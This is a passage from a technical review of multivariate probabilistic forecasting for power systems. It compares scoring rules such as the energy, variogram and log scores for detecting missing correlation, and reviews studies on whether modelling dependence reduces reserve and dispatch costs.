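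The summed-quantile baseline solves this problem, because its width is proportional to the sum of the sites' standard deviations. Call the independent, copula and summed-quantile widths I, C and Q. Then

ρ = (C² − I²)/(Q² − I²),

which is an average over pairs of sites that gives more weight to pairs with large errors. The 90% widths from the December test are 874, 7,438 and 14,727 MW, and they give a correlation of 0.25. The formula for equal sites would have given 0.10. The ratio (Q/I)² is 284, so for this purpose the 751 sites behave like 284 equal ones. If that number also holds for the longer test, the width ratio of 9.6 implies a correlation of about 0.32 instead of 0.12.

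These correlations, which the copula used, may not come only from shared weather. If the forecasts at most sites miss in the same direction just before sunset, the z values of those sites move together at that hour every day, which raises the estimated correlation. Recalibrating the site forecasts by hour would remove this part of the correlation, so a forecaster who recalibrates should also re-estimate the correlation matrix. Keeping the old matrix would count the sunset error twice, in the wider site forecasts and in the correlations.

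## Scoring whole scenarios

Checking the coverage of a fleet total tests only one number per hour. Scenarios with the right totals can still have unrealistic hourly changes or put the shortfalls in the wrong region, so forecasters also score all sites and hours together. These scores differ widely in their sensitivity to missing correlation, and the best-known one, the energy score, changes very little when correlation is missing.

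### Why site scores can't detect missing correlation

The usual score for a single quantity is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS),

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|,

where y is the outcome and X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast F. The first term is the average distance from the forecast to the outcome. The second allows for the part of that distance that comes from the forecast's own spread. Lower is better, and for a forecast without any spread the score is simply the absolute error.

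The CRPS averaged over every site and hour depends only on the marginal forecasts. The independent baseline, the summed-quantile baseline and a Gaussian copula all have the same marginals, so their averages differ only by sampling noise. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) notes more generally that no single-variable score, applied site by site, can distinguish forecasts that differ only in their dependence. The forecaster needs a score for the whole vector, or for a quantity that combines several sites or hours.

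A score should also give forecasters no reason to issue anything but their true beliefs. A score S is proper if, when outcomes Y come from a distribution G, no forecast F has a lower expected score than G itself:

E S(G, Y) ≤ E S(F, Y).

A score is strictly proper if every forecast other than the true distribution G has a higher expected score. Pinson and Tastu (2013), in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, point out that this guarantees nothing about the size of the difference, which may be too small to detect with a year of data.

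### The energy score

The energy score replaces the absolute differences in the CRPS with distances between vectors:

ES(F, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½E‖X − X′‖.

Here X is a whole scenario, y is the list of outcomes, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. The score is strictly proper, so in principle it detects any error in the joint forecast.

Suppose two plants have normally distributed forecasts, each with a standard deviation of 10 MW, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. If the scenarios have the right correlation, they are on average 17.43 MW from the outcome and from each other, so the expected energy score is half that, 8.71 MW. Scenarios that assume independent errors are on average 17.65 MW from the outcome and 17.72 MW from each other, so their expected score is 17.65 − 17.72/2 = 8.79 MW.

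Ignoring the correlation therefore raises the score by only 0.9%. A bias of 1.4 MW in the same direction at both plants would raise it just as much. The average squared distance depends only on the marginal forecasts, because the squared distance is the sum of the squared errors at the two plants. Correlation affects only how much the distance varies from one draw to the next.

Pinson and Tastu were the first to show this weakness systematically. They simulated pairs of normal variables and introduced errors in the mean, the variance or the correlation. Errors in the mean changed the energy score most and errors in correlation least. Pinson and Tastu also derived an upper limit on how much assuming independence can worsen the score of a normal forecast. The limit is 7.4% for two sites, reached when their forecast errors are perfectly correlated, and stays below 15% for more sites. Real forecast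 errors are rarely perfectly correlated, and at a correlation of 0.8 the two-site score worsens by less than 4%. Scheuerer and Hamill (2015) confirmed the score's low sensitivity to correlation for longer vectors and proposed the variogram score as a remedy.

### The variogram score

The variogram score compares differences between pairs of components:

VS(F, y) = Σ wᵢⱼ (|yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ)².

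The sum runs over all pairs i and j, the weights wᵢⱼ are usually 1, and the order p is usually 0.5 or 1. The forecaster estimates the expectation by averaging over the scenarios, as in *Generation and Evaluation of Space-Time Trajectories of Photovoltaic Power* (2016). If two plants produced 42 and 50 MW but their outputs differ by 14 MW on average in the scenarios, the pair adds (8 − 14)² = 36 to the score of order 1. Independent scenarios make neighbouring plants differ too much, so they score poorly.

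*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) notes that this score is proper but not strictly proper. Adding the same amount to every site leaves all the differences between sites unchanged, so the score stays the same. In the earlier example of 100 sites with a correlation of 0.1, each error consists of a local part with a standard deviation of 9.5 MW and a part common to all sites with a standard deviation of 3.2 MW. A forecast that leaves out the common part gets the same variogram score as the correct forecast, but it puts the standard deviation of the total at 95 MW instead of 330 MW. At any single site, the forecast's only error is that its distribution is 5% too narrow.

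### The log score

The log score, used earlier to compare covariance models, is −log f(y) for a forecast with joint density f. If the z values are jointly normal with correlation matrix R, the score equals ½ log|R| + ½ z′R⁻¹z plus a constant. It is strictly proper, and Yi and Seo's weather forecasts showed that it is sensitive to correlation.

The log score requires a density, but many methods produce scenarios without one, including the Schaake shuffle, ensemble copula coupling and the reuse of past errors. *Scoring rule nets* (2024) leaves out the log score because several of the models it compares have no explicit density, and the result depended heavily on how the density was estimated from samples. The Dawid–Sebastiani score avoids this problem by putting the scenarios' mean and covariance matrix into the log-score formula for a normal distribution, but it ignores every other feature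 of the forecast. It also requires more scenarios than dimensions, which for the MISO solar farms means more than 18,000.

### How the scores compare on the same mistake

The next table shows how much each expected score worsens when normal forecasts have the right marginals but the wrong dependence. It covers the two plants above and the fleet of 100 sites with a correlation of 0.1.

| Score | Two sites, independent | Two sites, summed quantiles | 100 sites, independent | 100 sites, summed quantiles |
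|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average CRPS of the sites | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Energy score | +0.9% | +3.4% | +0.1% | +10% |
| Variogram score, order 0.5 | +20% | +555% | +0.4% | +555% |
| Log score | +0.14 nats | Infinite | +4.0 nats | Infinite |
| CRPS of the total | +0.9% | +0.6% | +17% | +48% |

For two sites, the variogram score seems better than the energy score at detecting a false assumption of independence. The contrast is even greater at a correlation of 0.8, where assuming independence worsens the variogram score by 136% and the energy score by 2.9%. For the fleet, neither score detects the error well. The independent baseline's interval for the total is far too narrow, yet the energy score worsens by only 0.1% and the variogram score by 0.4%. Both scores mostly measure single sites or pairs, and a weak correlation barely affects any single pair. The CRPS of the total worsens by 17% because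 the total adds up the effect of all the pairs.

The summed-quantile baseline has an infinite log score because it allows only outcomes in which every site has the same PIT value. The log score therefore can't show whether that baseline is slightly or badly wrong.

### Small percentages can still be detectable

In *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, Ziel and Berk (2019) argued that the energy score should be judged by whether a test can tell two forecasts apart, not by percentage differences in their scores. The standard test, Diebold–Mariano, divides the average difference between the two forecasts' scores by its standard error. Because both forecasts are scored against the same outcomes, much of the day-to-day variation cancels in that difference. In Ziel and Berk's simulations, the energy score did comparably well at detecting wrong dependence, contrary to earlier studies.

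The two-plant example supports them. Suppose the forecaster scores the plants once a day and the days are independent. With either the energy score or the log score, the average score difference between the forecast that assumes independence and the correct one reaches twice its standard error after roughly 50 days. The variogram score of order 0.5 takes about 80 days, even though its percentage change is more than 20 times as large as the energy score's.

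The energy score has done worse in other tests. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) compares four scores on financial data and finds that the energy score is generally the worst at discriminating between models. The variogram score of order 2 separated some models strongly but often gave the wrong one the better score, while order 0.5 had the lowest error rate. In the 51-variable simulation by Browell and colleagues, the energy score could not separate any of the models, although the log score clearly penalised the covariance function with the wrong shape.

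These results are consistent with each other if the mistakes differ in size. The energy score can detect that a strong correlation is missing altogether, but it is too insensitive to distinguish between two reasonable estimates of the same matrix.

Ziel and Berk also proposed scoring the dependence separately, by applying the energy score to the PIT values instead of the megawatts. Marginal errors can distort this score too. If a forecast is too wide, its PIT values cluster around 0.5, and a wrong forecast may then score better than the true one. To correct this, they rank each site's PIT values over the whole test period and use the ranks, which are uniform by construction.

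No clear consensus on a score has emerged since, according to *Scoring rule nets*, which uses the energy score together with variogram scores of three orders. *Bivariate Postprocessing of Wind Vectors* (2026) uses the energy, variogram and log scores.

### The MISO test with 200 scenarios

Zhang and colleagues compared scenarios with and without a Gaussian copula for the MISO wind and solar farms described earlier, and for electricity demand in 6 load zones. Four weather-informed models supplied the marginal forecasts: two linear models and two neural networks, DeepAR and the Temporal Fusion Transformer. For each model, they drew 200 scenarios independently and 200 from the copula.

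They scored each set with the energy distance, which for a single outcome is twice the energy score. They calculated it over all sites and hours, and again over the 48 hourly totals. The variogram score required too much computation for every pair of sites and hours, so they applied it to the hourly totals and to each site's 48-hour sum. The table shows how the copula changed each score, as a range over the four models. Negative numbers are improvements.

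| Forecast | Energy distance, all sites and hours | Energy distance, hourly totals | Variogram score, hourly totals | Variogram score, site sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load | −0.3% to −0.1% | −8.4% to −2.1% | −3.9% to −0.4% | −4.8% to −2.2% |
| Wind | −0.5% to +0.1% | −18.9% to −3.0% | −13.8% to −2.2% | −3.2% to −1.4% |
| Solar | −0.3% to +0.8% | −20.4% to −6.9% | −4.3% to −1.3% | −2.7% to +0.3% |

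Computed over all dimensions, the energy distance changed by at most 0.8%, and it got slightly worse in four of the twelve comparisons. Computed on the hourly totals, it improved in every comparison, by 2% to 20%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the contrast to a result showing that, in high dimensions and with a fixed number of samples, the energy distance can detect differences only in the means and in the sum of the variances, neither of which a copula changes.

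The paper's text reports improvements in the variogram score of 0.4% to 5%, but its results table shows a wider range. For wind totals, the score improved by more than 13% with both linear models, and for solar site sums it worsened by 0.3% with DeepAR. The paper's formulas for the score also omit the square. This is probably only a misprint, because the reported values are too large for the unsquared version.

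The copula's benefit depended on the marginal forecasts. For wind and solar totals, it improved the energy distance by 18% to 20% with the linear models but by only 3% to 8% with the neural networks. DeepAR had the largest error for total wind output and gained the least, so more accurate forecasts don't explain the neural networks' smaller gains. Faults in DeepAR's marginal forecasts may have hidden some of the benefit.

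The test covers the second week of each month from January to September 2019. Nine weeks contain few independent weather situations, so a change of 2% or 3% could be due to chance. The improvement of nearly 20% for wind and solar totals is more convincing, and it appeared with two models, though both were tested on the same weather.

### Rank histograms and the PIT of derived quantities

A rank histogram can show what is wrong with a forecast, whereas a score only ranks it against others. For a single quantity, the forecaster ranks each outcome among its m scenarios, from 1 to m + 1, and counts how often each rank occurs. A flat histogram is consistent with calibration. A U shape means the spread of the scenarios is too narrow, a hump means it is too wide, and a slope suggests bias.

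Vectors have no natural order, so the forecaster has to define one. A common method counts how many of the vectors are no higher than each scenario, or than the outcome, at any site, then ranks the outcome by its count. This works for a few variables but fails for a fleet. With 20 independent sites, one scenario is below another at every site only about once in a million pairs. Nearly all the vectors then tie, and breaking the ties at random produces a flat histogram whether the forecast is good or bad.

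*Bivariate Postprocessing of Wind Vectors* reduces each vector to its energy score instead. The forecaster scores each scenario as if it were the outcome, then finds where the real outcome's score falls among those scores. This gives a PIT value for the whole vector, but if the PIT values are not uniformly distributed, it is hard to tell which fault in the forecast is responsible.

An energy forecaster usually learns more by choosing the quantity that matters, calculating it in every scenario and finding the share of scenarios that fall below the actual result, which is the result's PIT value. Pinson and Girard, in *Evaluating the quality of scenarios of short-term wind power generation*, proposed related checks on specific events in wind scenarios. Any proper score for a derived quantity is also proper for the joint forecast, but it detects only the errors that affect that quantity.

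| Quantity | PIT values if scenarios wrongly assume independence | When to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet total at one hour | Pile up near 0 and 1 | Setting reserves, trading a portfolio |
| Largest hourly change at a site | Pile up near 0 | Planning ramps or battery use |
| Highest hour at a site | Pile up near 0 | Checking line or capacity limits |

The table assumes positively correlated errors and calibrated marginals. Scenarios that treat hours as independent exaggerate both the largest change and the peak, so the actual values are low compared with the scenarios. For a fleet total, ignoring the correlation between sites can offset this exaggeration and hide the fault. A U shape for the total may also come from site forecasts that are too narrow, so the forecaster should check each site's PIT values first.

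### Two older studies of weather stations

In their 2012 copula study, Möller and colleagues tested 48-hour forecasts for 2008 at 60 stations in the US Northwest. They modeled the dependence between five weather variables at each station (maximum and minimum temperature, pressure, wind speed and rainfall), but not the dependence between stations. They estimated the correlations from 2007 data and used the same marginals for the copula and independent versions.

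The energy score was 0.585 with the copula and 0.586 without it. A gain this small is expected because the correlations were weak. At Seattle–Tacoma airport, the largest was 0.24, between maximum and minimum temperature. For two variables, ignoring a correlation of that size worsens the energy score by about 0.2%.

Möller and colleagues also measured how far the rank histograms were from flat by adding up the deviations of all the bins. The copula reduced this index from 0.071 to 0.066 over the 60 stations and from 0.047 to 0.019 at the airport. The larger drop at the airport is weak evidence because, with only 271 days and nine bins, chance alone would give even a perfectly calibrated forecast an index of about 0.14.

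Möller, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2018) later tested dependence between eleven German coastal stations in *Spatially adaptive, Bayesian estimation for probabilistic temperature forecasts*. They forecast temperature 24 hours ahead from a 50-run weather ensemble and compared the ensemble's own rank order with ranks shuffled separately at each station. They made this comparison for the raw ensemble and for three ways of correcting its bias and spread. The table shows the energy scores.

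| Marginal forecasts | Independent | Ensemble's rank order |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 6.32 | 6.37 |
| One correction for all stations | 5.40 | 5.24 |
| Separate correction for each station | 4.79 | 4.74 |
| Correction that varies smoothly over the map | 4.81 | 4.66 |

Assuming independence between stations improved the raw ensemble's scores, so a comparison of dependence models on the raw ensemble alone would have ranked it first. The raw runs were much too close together, and shuffling them at each station made whole scenarios differ more from one another, which partly offset the missing spread. After correction, keeping the ensemble's rank order scored 1% to 3% better than independence in all three cases, and the differences were significant in Diebold–Mariano tests.

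### A testing protocol

The following steps would avoid most of the problems above.

1. *Recalibrate the marginal forecasts, then hold them fixed.* Every dependence model should use the same values at each site and hour, in a different order. Every model also needs the same number of scenarios. With the usual formula, drawing only m random scenarios raises the expected energy score of a perfect forecast by a factor of 1 + 1/m. With 50 scenarios that is 2%, more than the cost of ignoring a correlation of 0.5 between two plants.

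2. *Include simple competitors.* These are the independent baseline, the summed-quantile baseline and whole vectors of past PIT values. The baselines show whether modelling correlation helps at all. The past errors show whether a fitted matrix or a neural network adds anything to the historical record.

3. *Choose the derived quantities before looking at the results.* For most fleets these include the total, the largest hourly change and the peak. The forecaster should score each with the CRPS or the Winkler score and plot its PIT values.

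4. *Add scores for the whole vector.* The energy and variogram scores together are a reasonable minimum, with the log score for models that have a density. Large plants dominate scores in megawatts, so it helps to divide output by capacity or to use z values. A better energy score is no guarantee of cheaper decisions, as the next section shows.

5. *Test the differences in blocks of time.* Because hourly forecasts overlap, a year of them contains far fewer than 8,760 independent tests. Ziel and Berk prefer forecast windows that don't overlap. Even then, one weather system can affect several days in a row. A simple solution is to average the score difference over each week and treat the weeks as the sample. If 26 weekly differences average 0.5 MW with a standard deviation of 1 MW, the standard error is about 0.2 MW and the difference is unlikely to be chance.

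## Whether modelling correlation improves decisions

A better forecast score doesn't necessarily reduce what a power system operator pays for fuel, reserves or shortfalls. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compared a machine-learning weather model with a classical one on several weather-dependent decisions. The better forecast did not reliably lead to the better decision, and the ranking of the two models changed even between similar tasks. For joint forecasts, measured savings range from about a tenth of reserve costs to almost nothing, depending largely on which quantities the operator pays for.

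### How correlation enters a cost

Suppose the cost of a decision is a sum of separate costs, one for each site. Then

E[g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ)] = E[g₁(x₁)] + … + E[gₙ(xₙ)].

Each term on the right depends on a single marginal forecast, so correlation does not affect the expected cost, however complicated the functions are. If every wind farm pays a fine for missing its own schedule, the expected total fine is the same whether the farms miss together or separately.

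Correlation matters if the cost depends nonlinearly on a joint quantity, such as a total, a ramp, a maximum or the flow on a congested line. Nonlinearity is needed because the expected value of a total depends only on the means. Examples include a penalty that starts once the total shortfall exceeds the reserve, and a limit on risk. Ramseyer, Jacobs and Paolone (2026), in *Polynomial Chaos with Dependent Random Variables for Ancillary Services Procurement*, give an example with eight uncertain reserve offers in two zones, where each zone must receive enough reserve with 99% probability. The offers add up, so their correlation affects how many the operator has to buy.

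A simple reserve problem, a case of what economists call the newsvendor problem, illustrates the cost of assuming the wrong correlation. Suppose each megawatt of reserve costs 0.1 and each megawatt of uncovered shortfall costs 1. Expected cost is lowest when the reserve equals the 90% quantile of the shortfall, because at that level another megawatt costs 0.1 and has a 10% chance of saving 1. The table shows the results for an operator who pools equally uncertain sites with normally distributed errors and wrongly assumes the errors are independent.

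| Sites | True correlation | Reserve held, relative to the cheapest level | Shortfall rate (target 10%) | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 91% | 12% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 82% | 15% | 3% |
| 9 | 0.2 | 62% | 21% | 14% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 30% | 35% | 56% |

The extra cost rises slowly at first because the money saved on reserve nearly offsets the cost of the additional shortfalls. In the second row, the reserve is 18% too low but the cost is only 3% too high. A correlation between a few sites can therefore be easy to detect but have little effect on cost.

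These percentages also refer only to the cost of reserves and shortfalls. If that cost is 3% of the operator's total bill, the 14% in the third row is 0.4% of the total.

### Reserves for a computing cluster

Yao and colleagues tested a cost that depends on a maximum. They forecast the power use of their 448-GPU cluster, which averages 31 kW, over one hour in 5-minute steps, four hours in 15-minute steps and 24 hours in hourly steps. The marginal forecasts came from a neural network and were close to calibrated, with 90% intervals that covered about 88% of outcomes.

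They turned these forecasts into 200 scenarios in four ways. The first drew each time step independently, and the second used a Gaussian copula. The third added whole sequences of past errors to the median forecast. The fourth was a Schaake shuffle that took its ranks from past errors instead of past outcomes.

The operator schedules the median forecast and buys one reserve, R, for the whole horizon. If D is the largest amount by which power use exceeds the schedule at any step, the cost is

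c_R R + c_S max(D − R, 0),

where c_R is the price of reserve and c_S the price of a shortfall. In the main test c_R was a tenth of c_S, so the operator sets R at the 90% quantile of D in the scenarios. The table gives the average cost at each horizon. The last two columns show how far the PIT values of the peak and of the largest upward ramp were from uniform, as a range over the three horizons, with 0 the best possible value and 1 the worst.

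| Scenarios | Cost, 1 hour | Cost, 4 hours | Cost, 24 hours | Peak mismatch | Ramp mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.353 | 0.668 | 1.002 | 0.52–0.66 | 0.70–0.88 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.333 | 0.621 | 0.935 | 0.14–0.16 | 0.35–0.42 |
| Past errors added | 0.390 | 0.714 | 1.026 | 0.06–0.17 | 0.07–0.12 |
| Schaake shuffle | 0.326 | 0.607 | 0.896 | 0.08–0.09 | 0.07–0.13 |

Because successive errors had correlations of 0.84 to 0.90, independent draws exaggerated the peak and led the operator to buy too much reserve. A day ahead, the operator held 9.43 kW of reserve with independent scenarios and had shortfalls 3.3% of the time. With the Schaake shuffle, it held 7.59 kW and had shortfalls 7.6% of the time, closer to the target of 10%. The smaller reserve cut the cost of reserve from 0.943 to 0.759 and raised the cost of shortfalls from 0.059 to 0.137, a net saving of 10.6%. The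 savings were 7.4% for one hour and 9.1% for four hours.

The Gaussian copula saved about 6% to 7%, or roughly two thirds to three quarters as much as the Schaake shuffle. Its ramps were still clearly biased, but the cost formula includes no cost for ramps, so an operator who pays for fast changes in power might find a larger difference between the two methods. Part of the copula's disadvantage may also arise because Yao and colleagues estimated its correlation matrix only once, from a single month of data.

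When reserve cost a fifth as much as a shortfall, the Schaake shuffle's savings rose to between 15.4% and 17.8%. The operator then needs only the 80% quantile of D, where assuming independence inflates the reserve by a larger factor. For 24 equally uncertain hours with normal errors, the reserve calculated under independence is 1.7 times the reserve under perfect correlation at the 95% quantile and 2.8 times at the 80% quantile.

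The test covered two months at one cluster, with overlapping forecasts and no confidence intervals for the costs. But the Schaake shuffle performed better than assuming independence at all three horizons and all three price ratios, which makes a chance result less likely.

#### Why added past errors cost more

For the next hour, adding past errors to the median forecast reproduced the ramps as well as the Schaake shuffle did. But at every horizon it cost more than assuming independence, including 10% more for the next hour. Its shortfall rates, from 7.6% to 11%, were close to the target, so the reserve was about right on average. However, the reserve hardly changed between calm and volatile periods, because the method added past errors in kilowatts without adjusting them to the current uncertainty.

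For example, suppose D follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 kW in calm periods and 3 kW in volatile ones, and both are equally common. The cheapest reserves are 2.3 kW in calm periods and 6.9 kW in volatile ones, which lead to shortfalls 10% of the time in each. Always holding 4.9 kW also leads to shortfalls 10% of the time overall, but in 0.7% of calm periods and 19% of volatile ones, and the average cost is 19% higher. Reusing past PIT values instead of past errors in kilowatts avoids this, because each day's marginal forecast then sets the spread.

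### Dispatch between European zones

Manoharan tested correlation between places rather than between hours. In this model, an operator schedules conventional power one hour ahead, using 20 scenarios of renewable output in several European zones. If output falls short, the operator buys expensive balancing power or imports from other zones as far as the lines allow. The operator doesn't buy reserves, and the model treats each hour separately.

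Each forecast is simply the previous hour's output, and each scenario adds one row of past errors. Manoharan compared these scenarios with the shuffled baseline from the first section, which has exactly the same marginal forecasts. An invented example with two zones and four scenarios shows the effect (in MW):

| Scenario | Error in zone A | Error in zone B | Total | B after shuffling | New total |
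|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −300 | −200 | −500 | 50 | −250 |
| 2 | −100 | −50 | −150 | −200 | −300 |
| 3 | 100 | 50 | 150 | 200 | 300 |
| 4 | 300 | 200 | 500 | −50 | 250 |

Zone B has the same four errors before and after, but the worst total shortfall drops from 500 to 300 MW. Any difference in cost between the two versions must come from the dependence between zones, so comparing them isolates the effect of dependence much better than replacing one forecasting model with another.

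Manoharan ran the comparison in ten settings, with up to four times today's renewable output and forecast errors up to eight times their historical size, and decided beforehand that the smallest saving that would matter in practice was 1% of dispatch cost. The largest saving was 0.64%, with renewable output tripled and errors multiplied by eight. With errors of realistic size, the saving was below 0.5%, and at today's level of renewables it was at most 0.05%. Wasted renewable power hardly changed.

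Twenty scenarios might be too few to represent joint shortfalls, so Manoharan repeated the most extreme setting with more. The saving fell from 0.64% with 20 scenarios to 0.47% with 50, 0.34% with 100 and 0.21% with 200, where the 95% confidence interval included zero. Using too few scenarios therefore doesn't explain why the saving was small.

The "real" dependence in this test is an average over errors pooled from all hours and all kinds of weather, so the operator gets the wrong dependence for both sunrise and midnight. A model that adapts to the hour or the weather might save more, and Manoharan lists testing one as future work.

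#### When the copula did worse than independence

Manoharan also fitted a Gaussian copula to the past errors. With errors of realistic size, it performed as well as the real error rows. With errors eight times as large, using the copula cost 0.90% more than assuming independence, while using the real rows cost 0.65% less, possibly because the copula has no tail dependence and so the operator prepares for the wrong kind of joint shortfall.

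The result is a reason for caution in extreme conditions, but it is weak evidence against the copula in general. The confidence interval, 0.03% to 1.78%, barely excludes zero, and this was one of four settings. The comparison is also noisier because the copula scenarios were new draws rather than a reordering of the same 20 errors. The check with more scenarios did not include the copula.

#### A withdrawn explanation

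In an earlier attempt, Manoharan trained a network to produce scenarios for all zones, either jointly or independently, and compared the costs. The operator in that model committed to each zone's mean forecast minus a multiple of its standard deviation. That rule ignores correlation between zones, so changing the correlation couldn't change the cost, and the training signal for correlation was exactly zero. The two versions differed in cost because they had different safety margins. Manoharan withdrew the result and recommends checking that the cost changes with dependence when every marginal forecast is held fixed.

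### Training forecasts on cost

Manoharan's test of decision-focused training uses the same safety-margin rule. In this training, a network learns to minimise the operator's cost instead of a forecast score. It cut costs by 2.82% in the four German zones and by 3.31% in a nine-zone grid, compared with training on the energy score. The saving in the nine-zone grid rose to 5.19% with twice the renewable output. In the German zones, the energy score worsened by 18.5%. In a separate series of runs, a 12% better energy score changed the cost by less than 0.1%. Training on cost took roughly 5 to 40 times as long as training on the energy score.

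Manoharan concludes that operators should prioritise cost-based training over modelling correlation. The figures support this less firmly than they seem to, because the savings come from two different dispatch problems. The rule also fixed the safety margin at one standard deviation, whatever the price of a shortfall. A network trained on cost can correct for an unsuitable margin by shifting its mean or inflating its standard deviation, but one trained on the energy score can't. Tuning the margin on past costs might achieve part of the same saving without retraining, but Manoharan didn't test this.

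### Joint forecasts for loads in one city

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Focused Scenario Generation and Selection for Efficient and Robust Grid Dispatch*, found a larger benefit from joint forecasts. They used a standard test grid with 14 buses (connection points) and 11 loads, and based the demand on electricity use in different parts of a city in southern China. The operator schedules power and buys reserves a day ahead, then uses the reserves once actual demand is known. As a precaution, the schedule must perform well across a range of distributions around the scenarios, an approach called distributionally robust optimisation.

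They trained three types of generative model, either separately for each load or jointly for all 11. Separate models produce independent scenarios. These are the average costs in dollars with conventional training on accuracy:

| Model | Separate | Joint | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 374,706 | 355,685 | 5.1% |
| Generative adversarial network | 372,536 | 354,610 | 4.8% |
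| Diffusion model | 367,380 | 360,903 | 1.8% |

With perfect forecasts the cost would have been 311,305 dollars, so joint forecasts removed between 12% and 30% of the cost of uncertainty.

Manoharan's much smaller estimate of the benefit of joint forecasts in this study, 0.34 to 1.66 percentage points, leaves out the direct saving in the table. It measures only how much more the operator gained from cost-based training when the forecasts were joint. Cost-based training and a learned choice of scenarios together cut the cost of the joint models by 0.7% to 1.7%. The study's own range is 0.80% to 2.02% because it divides by the cost with perfect forecasts. Modelling correlation therefore mattered more here than cost-based training, the opposite of Manoharan's ranking.

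Manoharan's main objection to the comparison is sound. Training one model for all loads can also change each load's forecast, so the saving may not come entirely from correlation. Zhou and colleagues report that the joint forecasts were only slightly more accurate than the separate ones for individual loads.

Better point forecasts are unlikely to explain the joint models' advantage. The study also tested a simple dispatch that uses a single forecast for each load and a fixed percentage of reserve, so correlation can't affect it. With this dispatch, using the joint models cost 0.2% to 7% more than using the separate ones. The joint models did better only when the operator used whole scenarios. Differences in the spread of the individual forecasts could still contribute to the advantage, and shuffling the joint scenarios separately for each load would settle whether they do.

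### Why the savings differ

| | Yao and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Manoharan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between | Time steps at one site | Loads in one city | Zones in several countries |
| Strength | 0.84 to 0.90 | Strong, no single figure | Typically 0.1 to 0.3 |
| What the operator pays for | Reserve for the largest error | Reserves, redispatch, shortfalls | Balancing power, shortfalls |
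| Saving as a share of | Reserve and shortfall costs | All operating costs | All dispatch costs |
| Saving | 7.4% to 10.6% | 1.8% to 5.1% | At most 0.64% |

The strength of the correlation is probably the most important difference. Successive errors at one site are nearly identical, while errors in different countries are only weakly correlated. The reserve calculation at the start also showed that cost rises slowly when the correlation is weak and there are few zones.

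The percentages also have different denominators. Yao and colleagues count only the cost of reserves and shortfalls, so their 10% might be less than 1% of a full electricity bill. Manoharan's total includes the cost of all conventional generation.

Transmission limits may further reduce the value of modelling correlation. If zones can't exchange more power, each has to cover its own shortfall, and the total cost approaches the sum of the zones' separate costs. In Manoharan's nine-zone grid, the lines linking Germany to France, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Poland were full in nearly every hour. But changing the line limits produced no clear pattern, so this explanation remains unproven.

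When Manoharan used a richer model with four successive hours, ramp limits and 10% of capacity kept free, the largest saving fell from 0.64% to 0.41%. This doesn't contradict the results for the computing cluster, because the richer model drew each hour's errors independently and didn't let the operator choose how much reserve to buy. No published test varies the strength of correlation, the pricing of reserves and the time horizon one at a time.

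### Batteries, power lines and long-term planning

In battery trading, the value of modelling correlation depends on the trader's attitude to risk. *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices* (Hirsch and Ziel, 2026) compares independent and Gaussian copula scenarios with the same marginals, using German prices from the end of 2018 to 2023. A trader who maximises expected profit gains nothing from the copula, because profit is a sum of prices times quantities, so only the expected prices matter.

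Correlation affects the estimate of risk for a trader who maximises the average profit over the worst 10% of scenarios. Profits should fall below the forecast's 10% threshold on 10% of days. For a battery that takes four hours to charge and charges once a day, profits fell below the threshold on about 25% of days with independent scenarios and 17% with the copula. Such a battery buys and sells in blocks of several hours, and independent draws probably understate the uncertainty in each block's average price.

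Better risk estimates did not always lead to higher profits. Under strong risk aversion, the highest profits came from a simpler price model with less accurate forecasts, but profits with that model fell below the threshold on about 32% of days. Hirsch and Ziel therefore advise against ranking forecasts by trading profit alone.

Correlation between wind power and a power line's capacity can make the same decision riskier or safer, depending on which way the line carries power. Roh and Kim (2025), in *Integrating Conductor Health into Dynamic Line Rating and Unit Commitment*, studied lines whose capacity depends on the weather, because wind cools them. If a line brings power towards a wind farm's area, unexpectedly weak wind both increases the flow and reduces the cooling. If the line carries the farm's power away, weak wind reduces both the flow and the cooling, so the lower flow offsets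 part of the risk.

Roh and Kim tested this on a model of the Texas grid by scrambling the scenarios to remove the correlation, much as Manoharan did. Accounting for correlation lowered the scheduled flow by 3% on a line of the first kind and raised it by 15% on a line of the second kind. They report the change in flows but not in costs, so their result shows that correlation affects the decision but not how much the effect is worth.

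In investment planning, a wrong estimate of correlation can be costly. *Joint Planning and Operations of Wind Power under Decision-dependent Uncertainty* (2025) compares methods for planning wind power. The method that used correlations had the lowest median cost, but its costs varied more than the others', which the paper links to estimation errors.

Planners deciding how much backup capacity a system needs care about the hours when demand is high and renewable output is low. *Resource Adequacy with Renewables and Storage* (2026) argues that a Gaussian copula understates the risk of such hours whatever its correlation matrix, because it has no tail dependence. How much that matters depends on how extreme the event is and whether real weather has tail dependence. The paper's alternative is to simulate demand, wind and sunlight together from the historical weather record, which avoids choosing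 a copula.

### Questions to ask before paying for a dependence model

1. *Does the decision respond to correlation at all?* The forecaster can take whole past error vectors, shuffle each site's values separately and run the decision with both versions. If the schedule or the reserve barely changes, a better dependence model won't save money. This test needs no new model and takes little time.

2. *How much could better forecasts save?* The difference between the current cost and the cost with perfect forecasts is an upper limit. In the study by Zhou and colleagues it was 15% to 17% of the cost with separate forecasts. If it is only 1%, even a large improvement in the joint forecast will be hard to notice.

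3. *Are the relevant errors correlated?* *Source-Agnostic Sizing of Flexibility Reserves* (2026) reports correlations between load, wind and solar errors in New York's grid zones that never exceed 0.09 in size and average about −0.02. With only three sources of error, there is little to gain from modelling those links. The figures don't cover correlation between zones or between hours, which could still be strong.

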